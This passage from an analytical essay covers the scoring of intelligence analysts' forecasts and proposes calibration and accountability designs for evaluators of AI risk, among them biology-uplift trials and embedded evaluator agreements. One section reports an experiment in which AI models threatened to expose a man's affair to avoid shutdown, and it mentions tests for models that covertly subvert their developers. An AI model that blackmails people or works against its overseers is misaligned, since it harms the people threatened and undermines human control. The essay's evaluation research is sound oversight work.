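Under pure process accountability, b is zero and pay is all salary. Raising b rewards effort, but it also makes pay depend on luck. Bad luck that lowers results by 10 units, for example, lowers pay by 10b. The more luck matters, the more salary people will want for accepting this risk. Tetlock and Mellers therefore expect analysts, who see a lot of randomness in their work, to prefer a secure salary for following procedure.

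But analysts on a fixed salary can still lose their careers through bad luck if an attack leads to an inquiry, and they can reduce that risk by overwarning. Process accountability removes this incentive only if the people who investigate disasters also agree to judge analysts by their process.

### Early attempts at a batting average

Agencies tried to score themselves long before the 2004 law. In 1951, according to Riehle, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions since 1947. It judged 25 correct, three incorrect (all about China) and eight not yet proved incorrect. The tally did not reflect the committee's failure to foresee the Berlin blockade of 1948 or North Korea's attack on the South in 1950, because a score based only on what analysts chose to write about omits the threats they never mentioned.

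The surprise in Korea also led the American office that wrote National Intelligence Estimates to begin "validity studies" in 1955. Sherman Kent, who directed the office, thought it entirely legitimate to ask how often an estimator was right, but found no question harder to answer. His deputy, Abbot Smith, tried to calculate this rate and concluded that it was impossible. Reviewers often couldn't find out what a foreign government had decided, or had to wait years to see whether a forecast would come true.

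ODNI's graders have sometimes checked accuracy when an agency asked them to. A declassified 2016 report found that 87% of forward-looking judgments across the intelligence agencies proved accurate, compared with about 56% for the Office of Naval Intelligence. But the report classed 45% of all judgments as unclear. Accuracy rates also don't show how many errors were false alarms.

### A market inside the agencies

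The Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ODNI and its research agency IARPA opened in 2010, avoided much of this difficulty because its questions were precise and set in advance. Participants on a classified network used points to buy and sell shares in possible events. Suppose a share was worth one point if North Korea tested a nuclear weapon by a given date. A price of 0.60 then implied a chance of about 60%. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts.

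The market had little influence on what policymakers read. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports cited it while it ran. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, took over the market but later handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a permanent service was outside their job of developing new methods, and the market closed after its funding ended in 2020. None of the officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to use forecasts from polls like those in IARPA's ACE tournament in a finished report.

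### Was the market more accurate than the reports?

*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the market with 41 highly regarded intelligence reports from 2012 to 2014. The researchers turned 99 of the reports' forecasts into questions on the market. The reports rarely gave numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The researchers compared each estimate with the market's price on the day the analyst submitted it. On average, the market's price was 11.4 percentage points closer to what happened than the analysts' estimates were.

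This comparison is weak because each reader had to state a personal forecast on the same question before opening a report. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, doubts that readers could then disregard their own forecasts. He found a correlation of 0.52 between those forecasts and the probabilities the readers attributed to the reports.

| Forecast | Mean Brier score |
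|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading the report | 0.194 |
| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| The same, updated for later events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading the report | 0.150 |

Readers working alone did about as well as the market, and did worse only when they had to guess what somebody else's report implied. The reports may therefore have looked inaccurate because their wording was hard to turn into numbers. For example, a report might say that a country was "more at risk" of violence, while the question asked whether fighting between two groups would kill at least 100 people in a week.

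Mandel concludes that the study neither proves nor disproves the market's advantage. He recommends giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way. Even if the market did clearly better, the reason would still need explaining, because its participants chose their own questions, received regular feedback and faced much less pressure than analysts who had to defend a report.

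The study also found that the readers' own forecasts and the probabilities they attributed to the reports were both too high on the whole, which Mandel says is common when people give too little weight to low base rates. It isn't clear whether the reports overstated the probabilities or the readers overestimated them. An agency could find out by having analysts record a probability when they write a report.

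### Cosmic Bazaar and the RAND Forecasting Initiative

Other government-linked projects have used prediction polls, in which people state probabilities directly instead of trading shares. *Modernizing Defense Through Crowdsourcing* lists two as active: the United Kingdom's Cosmic Bazaar and INFER Public, an American platform that became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. It is unclear whether either was still running in 2026, and no public evidence shows that either changed how agencies judge their analysts.

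The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* argues that ODNI should use crowd forecasting. It quotes Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, who reasons that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions of dollars, so improving forecasting accuracy by one percentage point could be worth tens of billions. This is a reason to try scoring, but it assumes leaders would have acted on the better forecasts.

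### Why analysts and managers resist

Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals who knew the American projects how such efforts could become permanent. Fifteen mentioned bureaucratic obstacles, such as analysts having no professional reason to use the forecasts or no office being responsible for them. Fourteen mentioned decision-makers' lack of interest, and twelve said that people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. Only two complained that the platforms were hard to use, and two that they were hard to trust.

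A few interviewees mentioned fear of exposure. One speculated that mid-level officials would worry about a system that recorded where they had been wrong, and another said that analysts often fear being second-guessed. These remarks are weak evidence that people avoid scores to avoid blame, since the first was a guess about other people's motives. No office was responsible for the market, and that would have been enough to end it even if nobody had feared it.

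Analysts may also expect criticism whatever they do, and so see a scoring system as one more way to fail. Riehle recounts that in 2018 the new commander of Estonia's defence forces, General Martin Herem, reportedly told his intelligence chief that failure was part of the job description. Herem said people would criticise the chief for raising the alarm if he warned of a war and none came, even if Estonia's mobilisation had deterred the enemy, and for staying silent if war broke out without a warning.

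On decision-makers' lack of interest, one interviewee argued that few important decisions depend on whether a chance is 20% or 40%. That may be true when both figures are well above the point where a government would act. But if officials take precautions at 10%, the difference between 5% and 15% determines whether they act, and overwarning does much of its harm in this range.

Mark Lowenthal and Ronald Marks, both former CIA officials, argue in *Is U.S. Intelligence Analysis as Good as It Gets?* (2015) that scoring individual calls misses what matters. They cite a review by Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA, which found that American intelligence had been right about three times out of four. But Kerr thought it better to ask how useful the work had been, and concluded that it had kept policymakers reasonably well informed through fifty years of crises. Lowenthal and Marks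 add that much analysis concerns long-term trends and policymakers want timely expertise, which a crowd's average doesn't provide.

They are right that an accurate forecast can be useless. Riehle gives the example of an October 1990 estimate that correctly predicted Yugoslavia's violent break-up but had little effect on American policy, partly because officials were preoccupied with the Soviet Union. But it is risky to judge analysts by their usefulness when they are already tempted to overwarn. A warning gives officials something to do, whereas an all-clear usually lets them carry on as before, so rewarding influence would give analysts another reason to warn. Kerr's figure of three out of four is also an average, so it doesn't show whether the other quarter were misses or false alarms, or how difficult the questions were.

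Lowenthal and Marks doubt that process standards work either. They think writing standards into law has no effect on analysts, and they ask who would decide whether to punish an analyst for breaking them. They would rather the public accepted that intelligence is sometimes wrong and agencies studied their serious errors without political recriminations. This would reduce the incentive to overwarn if legislators kept to this approach after an attack, but an agency can't make them.

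### What supporters of scoring reply

Supporters of scoring have good evidence that at least some intelligence judgments are clear enough to check, despite complaints that they are too vague. Directive 203 already tells analysts to write clearly enough for others to assess their accuracy. Stastny and Lehner drew up 105 questions from real reports, and the market's administrators resolved all but two, including all 28 that the researchers had deliberately left imprecise. However, the researchers had picked passages that looked promising, so the success rate for everything analysts write would be lower.

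Deadlines create a different scoring problem. Tetlock and Mellers ask how to score an expert who said in 1988 that the Soviet Union would collapse within ten years but not within five. It collapsed in 1991, so the expert was wrong about the first five years but much closer than most others. An agency could ask for a separate probability for each period, then penalise the five-year forecast and give credit for the ten-year one.

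Tetlock and Mellers share the concern that an average can hide the most important failures. They point out that the public has little patience with an agency that misses a catastrophe and replies that 99% of its reports were right. They propose separate contests for rare and common events, and for short-range and long-range forecasts. They also warn that analysts who become good at predicting rare disasters may become less accurate on routine questions, which an agency could discover only by scoring both.

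Fear of exposure may depend on how managers introduce the scores. Tetlock and Mellers advise managers to make clear that they only want to find out what works, so that analysts do not take scoring as a sign of distrust.

Without scores, agencies cannot tell whether their remedies work. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock argue that agencies adopted many of their analytic techniques because influential insiders recommended them, not because anyone had shown they improved accuracy. One such insider, Richards Heuer, developed a method for comparing competing explanations. He wrote in 2010 that he would be inclined to trust his common sense over any test of the method that did not reproduce exactly how analysts used it. In a later experiment, analysts trained in the method and told to use it gave less consistent probabilities than untrained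 colleagues.

Fifteen of the officials interviewed by Samotin and colleagues supported a modest reform that would require analysts to mention any relevant crowd forecast and explain why they disagreed with it. An analyst who wrote 25% when the crowd said 8% would have to justify the difference before anyone knew the outcome. This could expose an exaggeration much sooner than scoring the analyst's forecasts for years. But it would not help if the crowd exaggerated too, and some interviewees feared that analysts would treat the requirement as a formality.

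### Scores without consequences

None of these projects changed what happens to an analyst after a miss. The prediction market rewarded good forecasters with points, and Canada's long accuracy study produced no published evidence that scores affected careers. Under Directive 203, analysts can complain confidentially to an ombuds about bias or political pressure, but the directive doesn't protect an analyst who honestly put the chance of an attack at 3% shortly before it happened.

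To find out whether scoring reduces false alarms, an agency would have to identify which forecasts concerned threats and score them for a year or two before telling anyone. It could then show the scores to analysts in randomly chosen offices and compare their later false alarms and misses with those of analysts in the other offices.

The programme would also have to survive changes of staff. Riehle managed counterintelligence analysis for the Department of Defense in 2011 and 2012 and found a grading system that nobody took seriously. He and his colleagues revived it and trained the graders to apply the standards consistently, but the revived system did not last long after he left.

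## Which designs could calibrate evaluators of AI risk?

Evaluators of AI risk have some of the same reasons to overwarn as intelligence analysts, since a needless precaution probably attracts less blame than a disaster they dismissed. But many work for the companies that build the systems, or depend on those companies for access, and a warning can delay a product, so they may also warn too little. Scoring could discourage both errors when researchers can test a judgment within a year or so. For catastrophes that nobody can wait to observe, evaluators would need reviews of their reasoning and weaker kinds of scoring. The case for using these designs on AI evaluators is an inference from research on intelligence analysts and volunteer forecasters.

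### Who judges AI risk, and what do they state?

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models before release. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models, as do outside evaluators, most of them non-profits. METR measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers, and SecureBio tests what models know about dangerous biology. Forecasting panels make predictions instead. For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted what would happen if AI sped up AI research.

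Evaluators usually give a model questions or tasks and study its responses. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), a company may make a model refuse certain requests if it proves very capable in biology or hacking, and may postpone the release if it finds bad behaviour. OpenAI compares its results with danger thresholds it wrote down beforehand. A model counts as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

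An evaluator can report that a model has reached a threshold, that it has not, or that this "cannot be ruled out". The last option commits the evaluator only to a probability above zero. The evaluator can then claim to have given a warning if the danger appears, or to have called it only possible if it never does. Analysts get the same protection when they write that an attack "could" happen.

Such a judgment can be scored only if the evaluator adds a probability, a test and a date. The figures in these examples are invented.

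| Usual wording | Scorable version |
|---|---|
| We cannot rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. | There is a 15% chance that, in a randomised trial ending by June 2027, novices using this model without safeguards will complete a set laboratory task at least twice as often as novices using only the internet. |
| The model has not reached the threshold. | There is a 5% chance that a second team, with the same access and 200 hours of work, will get the model past the threshold by March 2027. |
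| We found no attempt by the model to subvert its developers. | There is a 10% chance that an investigator with access to all the company's logs will confirm such an attempt by September 2027. |

The test must be large enough to distinguish a real effect from luck. Suppose a trial has 75 people in each group and the true success rate is 6% in both. Luck alone would make the AI group at least twice as successful about one time in five, so an evaluator who raised a false alarm could still score well. A larger trial or an easier task would reduce this problem.

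Somebody also has to commit to running the test. If a company tests only the models its evaluators call dangerous, nobody will find out which other models the evaluators wrongly passed.

### The rating of ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could search the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product the company had rated High for biological risk. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report published with it, acknowledged having no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition of High. OpenAI called the rating precautionary.

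On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the model did no better than its predecessors, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than the earlier models but worse than the median scientist with a PhD. It correctly answered four of SecureBio's ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it could speed up the work of people with laboratory experience, but they found errors that could set those people back by months.

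OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together carry a model across it. This is sensible because a company that looked only at the latest improvement might never find one big enough to act on. But readers can't tell whether it thought the chance of having crossed the threshold was 5% or 60%. OpenAI used almost the same words when it rated GPT-5 in August 2025.

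In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised OpenAI for choosing a High rating without definitive evidence of risk. No one could yet check whether the rating was right. If evaluators can expect credit for a warning whether or not it proves right, they have a reason to warn.

### What the laboratory trial found

While OpenAI was preparing that release, researchers were running the largest public experiment on whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI's large language models (the systems behind chatbots) with the safety filters switched off.

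For eight weeks, both groups worked without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI help completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

These results don't show that OpenAI's rating was wrong, most obviously because ChatGPT agent was not among the models Hong and colleagues list. Participants had o3 and other models from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks.

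The trial was also too small to exclude a moderate effect. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

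Bayes' theorem shows how far the result should change someone's mind. Using the baseline success rate that best fits each case, the observed counts are about 0.4 times as probable if AI help doubled the odds of success as if it made no difference. Someone who had thought a doubling 30% likely and no effect 70% likely should now think a doubling about 15% likely. If the alternative were a tripling, the 30% should fall to about 7%. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, which ran the trial, likewise claims only "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

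Some other results suggest that AI did help. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the internet group, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

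The trial and the threshold also concern different people. Hong and colleagues measured the average effect on volunteers. Most were undergraduates, and 40% never uploaded an image for the AI to examine. A danger threshold has to cover the most determined and skilful novice, and the researchers warn against treating their results as a worst case. But they also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and let them do each task separately, advantages a real attacker would not have.

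### Errors in both directions

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most forecasters overestimated both groups. The table gives median forecasts for two of the subgroups and for all forecasters together. The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the two subgroups shown.

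| Forecasters | Success with internet only | Success with AI help | AI figure divided by internet figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to the actual percentages and the virologists were furthest away. But the virologists' main error was to greatly underestimate how hard laboratory work is for novices without AI. Their medians imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, which is closer to the result than the doubling implied by the superforecasters' medians. An organisation that scored only the percentages would wrongly conclude that the virologists' main error was to exaggerate what AI can do. Questions about AI risk should therefore ask separately about the effect of AI and what people can do without it.

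Forecasters have made the opposite error about how fast AI improves. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6%. One surprise cannot show that people are badly calibrated, but Parry and colleagues also observe that AI has been outpacing most forecasters' near-term expectations on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models.

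A more recent set of forecasts looks too low as well. METR's "80% time horizon" is the length of software task that an AI system completes four times out of five, measured by how long a human expert would need. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

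On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's forecast. The forecasts are for the end of December, almost eight months later. The experts' median would be exactly right only if the record rose by just 18 more minutes in that time, so an underestimate looks much more likely than an overestimate.

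These results come from a few questions, so they are weak evidence of a general pattern. They suggest that evaluators could underestimate what a model can do in a test and overestimate how much that ability would help a novice in a laboratory. Telling evaluators to be either more alarmed or less alarmed would correct one error but worsen the other.

### Pressure to warn and pressure to stay quiet

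Critics accuse some evaluators of exaggerating. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute on tests of whether models secretly pursue their own aims. The institute found that researchers often relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and overstated what their results showed. In one experiment at Anthropic, models with access to a fictional man's emails threatened to reveal his affair if he shut them down. The researchers had deliberately removed the models' other options until a model resorted to blackmail.

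The researchers defended the blackmail experiment as a way to find out what models can do and to teach people about the risks. It may be sound as a demonstration, but it becomes overwarning if readers take it as an estimate of how often models blackmail people. Stating a probability of blackmail in ordinary use would prevent that mistake.

Commercial pressure pushes evaluators of AI risk toward warning too little, because companies control what outside evaluators can see and often pay for their work. In October 2026, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs may tell evaluators less.

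Blame for a miss and the cost of delay do not simply cancel out. The earlier model of scoring and blame can include both. As before, an evaluator believes a danger has probability p, reports r, and pays k times the squared error plus blame of B(1 − r) if the danger proves real. Now add a cost of D·r for upsetting the company, which the evaluator pays whether or not the warning is right. The best report for the evaluator is

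r = p + (pB − D)/2k,

within the limits of 0 and 1. Suppose B equals k and D is a tenth of k. An evaluator who believes 10% will report 10%, but one who believes 5% will report 2.5%, and one who believes 40% will report 55%. The same person therefore plays down unlikely dangers and exaggerates likely ones. If catastrophes from AI are improbable but very harmful, fear of upsetting the company could matter more than fear of blame.

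A proper scoring rule penalises both overwarning and underwarning, but the score has to matter enough to evaluators to outweigh outside pressures. An evaluator's funding and access should therefore not depend on whether the company liked the last report.

### Scores for what models can do

Predictions about what an AI model can do are easier to score than most intelligence predictions. Developers release new models often, so evaluators could quickly learn how accurate their predictions were. Researchers can also check a warning after a developer has acted on it, by having another team test a copy of the model kept without safeguards. When officials prevent an attack by adding guards, nobody can go back and see what would have happened without them. Retesting therefore largely removes the problem of warnings that prevent what they predict, at least for judgments about a model's capabilities.

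Many of these questions also concern outcomes that are neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible, which makes exaggeration easier to detect. Suppose an evaluator gives a 40% chance to results that really have a 20% chance. A reviewer would need about 40 independent forecasts to be likely to notice. Twenty questions about one model are not independent, because a single misjudgment of that model could distort all the forecasts. The 40 forecasts would therefore have to cover many models, and someone other than the evaluator should choose the questions.

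Evaluators should also have to predict the results of tests more realistic than the ones they run. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make results meaningful outside the settings in which researchers tested the model. An evaluator who predicted only benchmark scores could have an excellent forecasting record and still be wrong about what people can do with a model.

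Laboratory trials could provide the realistic tests. In a METR post on the lessons of the novice trial (2026), Luca Righetti, who helped run it, points out that companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and that four leading models came out while the trial was under way. He proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside the benchmarks companies use for each model. The novice trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks.

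Righetti found it very useful that people had recorded their predictions before the novice trial. He recommends this to help policymakers interpret results, but the same records could also be used to hold evaluators to account. Each evaluator who had judged a model would predict the result of the next trial, and the organisers would score the predictions. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey have already made one prediction that could be compared with a future trial. After learning the 2025 results, they expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat.

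### Credit for a threshold not reached

An evaluator who correctly reports that a model falls short of a threshold spares the public needless restrictions. But a fixed bonus for such findings would also reward evaluators who didn't look hard, so credit should depend on the probability they stated and on whether the finding holds up in a later test.

That test has to specify how hard the second team may try. OpenAI describes its own evaluations as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or additional tools might bring out abilities that its testers missed. Righetti notes that outsiders may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. An evaluator who correctly judged a model safe in January could therefore be wrong about what it could do by June, after people had improved it. The original question should state whether it covers such later improvements.

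Testing every model twice would be expensive, but a company could retest all the models that came close to a threshold and a random sample of the others. Without the random sample, evaluators would learn that a confident all-clear is never checked. The second team may also want to build a reputation by overturning the first team's finding, so the company should hold it accountable for its own probabilities too.

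### Catastrophes that nobody can score

Nobody can calibrate evaluators' forecasts of AI-caused pandemics by counting how many occur. Process review is the obvious substitute, but reviewers need to see the evaluator's probability, which the raters in the ten-month tournament did not. Reviewers should first read the evidence and write down their own probability, then ask the evaluator to explain any large difference. Hybrid accountability worked nearly as well as outcome accountability in the tournament, so an accountability system could probably score evaluators' near-term forecasts and review their reasoning about catastrophes.

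Reviewers can also check whether an estimate is consistent with the evaluator's other beliefs. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3% if a new laboratory trial found that 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. Suppose one evaluator accepts those three figures and gives the three trial results probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. The overall chance of an outbreak must then be

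0.80 × 0.3% + 0.15 × 0.7% + 0.05 × 1.3% = 0.41%.

If the evaluator's report puts it at 2%, a reviewer can point out the contradiction without waiting for 2028. This check would catch an evaluator who inflates only the headline figure but miss one who inflates every figure consistently, though the forecast of the trial result would eventually get a score.

Reciprocal scoring can score people even on questions that nobody can answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewarding each person for predicting the median forecast of another group. If everyone expects the others to work hard and report honestly, the best way to predict them is to work out the true answer.

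Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who predicted things such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. They told one group that accuracy would decide who won a prize, a second that the prize would go to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that nobody would score them. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the third. On another measure, which used the whole range of each person's forecasts, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

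That is encouraging, but the second group had to predict superforecasters who were competing for accuracy on questions with known answers. If the questions were about a catastrophe, neither group would ever learn the truth. In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters used the method to estimate how 13 policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The researchers think the recommendations hold up well in hindsight, but that is a less rigorous test than the one in the first study.

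The method could also spread defensive overwarning. In Karger and colleagues' mathematical model, a forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about matching the others, with weight π. If t is the forecaster's own estimate and m is what the others will probably say, the best report is

r = (αt + πm)/(α + π).

Karger and colleagues assume that everyone's information is unbiased, so t and m should be the same. But suppose an evaluator believes a risk is 5%, expects frightened peers to say 15%, and cares three times as much about matching them as about being right. The evaluator's best report is then 12.5%. If the peers instead depend on AI companies and play down the risk, the same evaluator will report less than 5%. Karger and colleagues recognise that forecasters may adjust for each other's biases, and recommend using only people with strong track records.

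For AI, the group whose answers others predict should therefore be people who have scored well on near-term AI questions and have no stake in a developer's success. Their names should be secret, because friends in different groups could otherwise coordinate their answers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend using the method alongside ordinary accuracy scores, including to judge how insightful people's explanations are and how much good a policy would do.

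Organisers also have to distinguish what people believe from what they expect others to say. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report on its AI expert panel because of an error involving a question that asked members to predict the panel's own view. An official who confused the two could think that experts feared something when they only expected their colleagues to fear it.

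### Who should set the threshold?

OpenAI wrote the definition of High, judged whether ChatGPT agent met it and decided what to do. When one organisation does all three, outsiders can't tell a high estimate from a low tolerance for risk. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be 19 times as bad as putting needless safeguards on a harmless one, safeguards are worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. If a separate body set that threshold, an evaluator who put the chance at 20% could say so, and the body would order the safeguards. If a laboratory trial later lowered the estimate to 10%, the safeguards should stay, and nobody would have reason to call the original decision a mistake.

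Needless safeguards have drawbacks. Righetti mentions models that refuse to answer legitimate scientific questions, a problem that will matter more as AI becomes more useful to scientists. He advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are urgent, and to consider in advance which results would require them. If companies published these criteria, they would find it harder to change them after seeing an inconvenient result.

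In a 2026 essay described by The Decoder, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for qualified outsiders to test models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency could block models it found too dangerous, much as American regulators inspect aircraft. Anthropic had supported state transparency bills, including SB 315 in Illinois, but Amodei no longer considers transparency enough. His plan would separate the tester from the decision-maker, but the agency would still need to say what probability of harm it would accept so that testers didn't have to guess it.

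### What the 2026 pledges cover

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord, pledging among other things to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. NPR notes that the steps are voluntary and that evaluators lack uniform rules.

Anthropic has since let six METR employees work inside the company. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, they have nearly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, although it can remove material in a few categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly if it thinks the company has removed too much. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect.

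Other evaluators have less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, and at the lowest, which includes SecureBio, evaluators need Anthropic's permission to publish. If Anthropic released only reassuring findings, it would distort any record of these evaluators' accuracy, so a fair score would have to include unpublished findings. Money can also compromise independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it while the two run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

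OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

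The reported terms of these agreements cover access, payment and publication. None requires evaluators to state probabilities or record how accurate their findings turn out to be. Apollo, for example, will assess whether models have attempted subversion during internal use and whether strong tests can provoke it. For each conclusion, Apollo could state the probability that a later investigation will overturn it.

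An outside body could score evaluators' forecasts without making them public. Evaluators could give it their probabilities and the exact questions before each test, and it could later publish only the scores. The public would then learn whether events that METR gave a 10% chance had happened about 10% of the time, without seeing confidential information from Anthropic or OpenAI.
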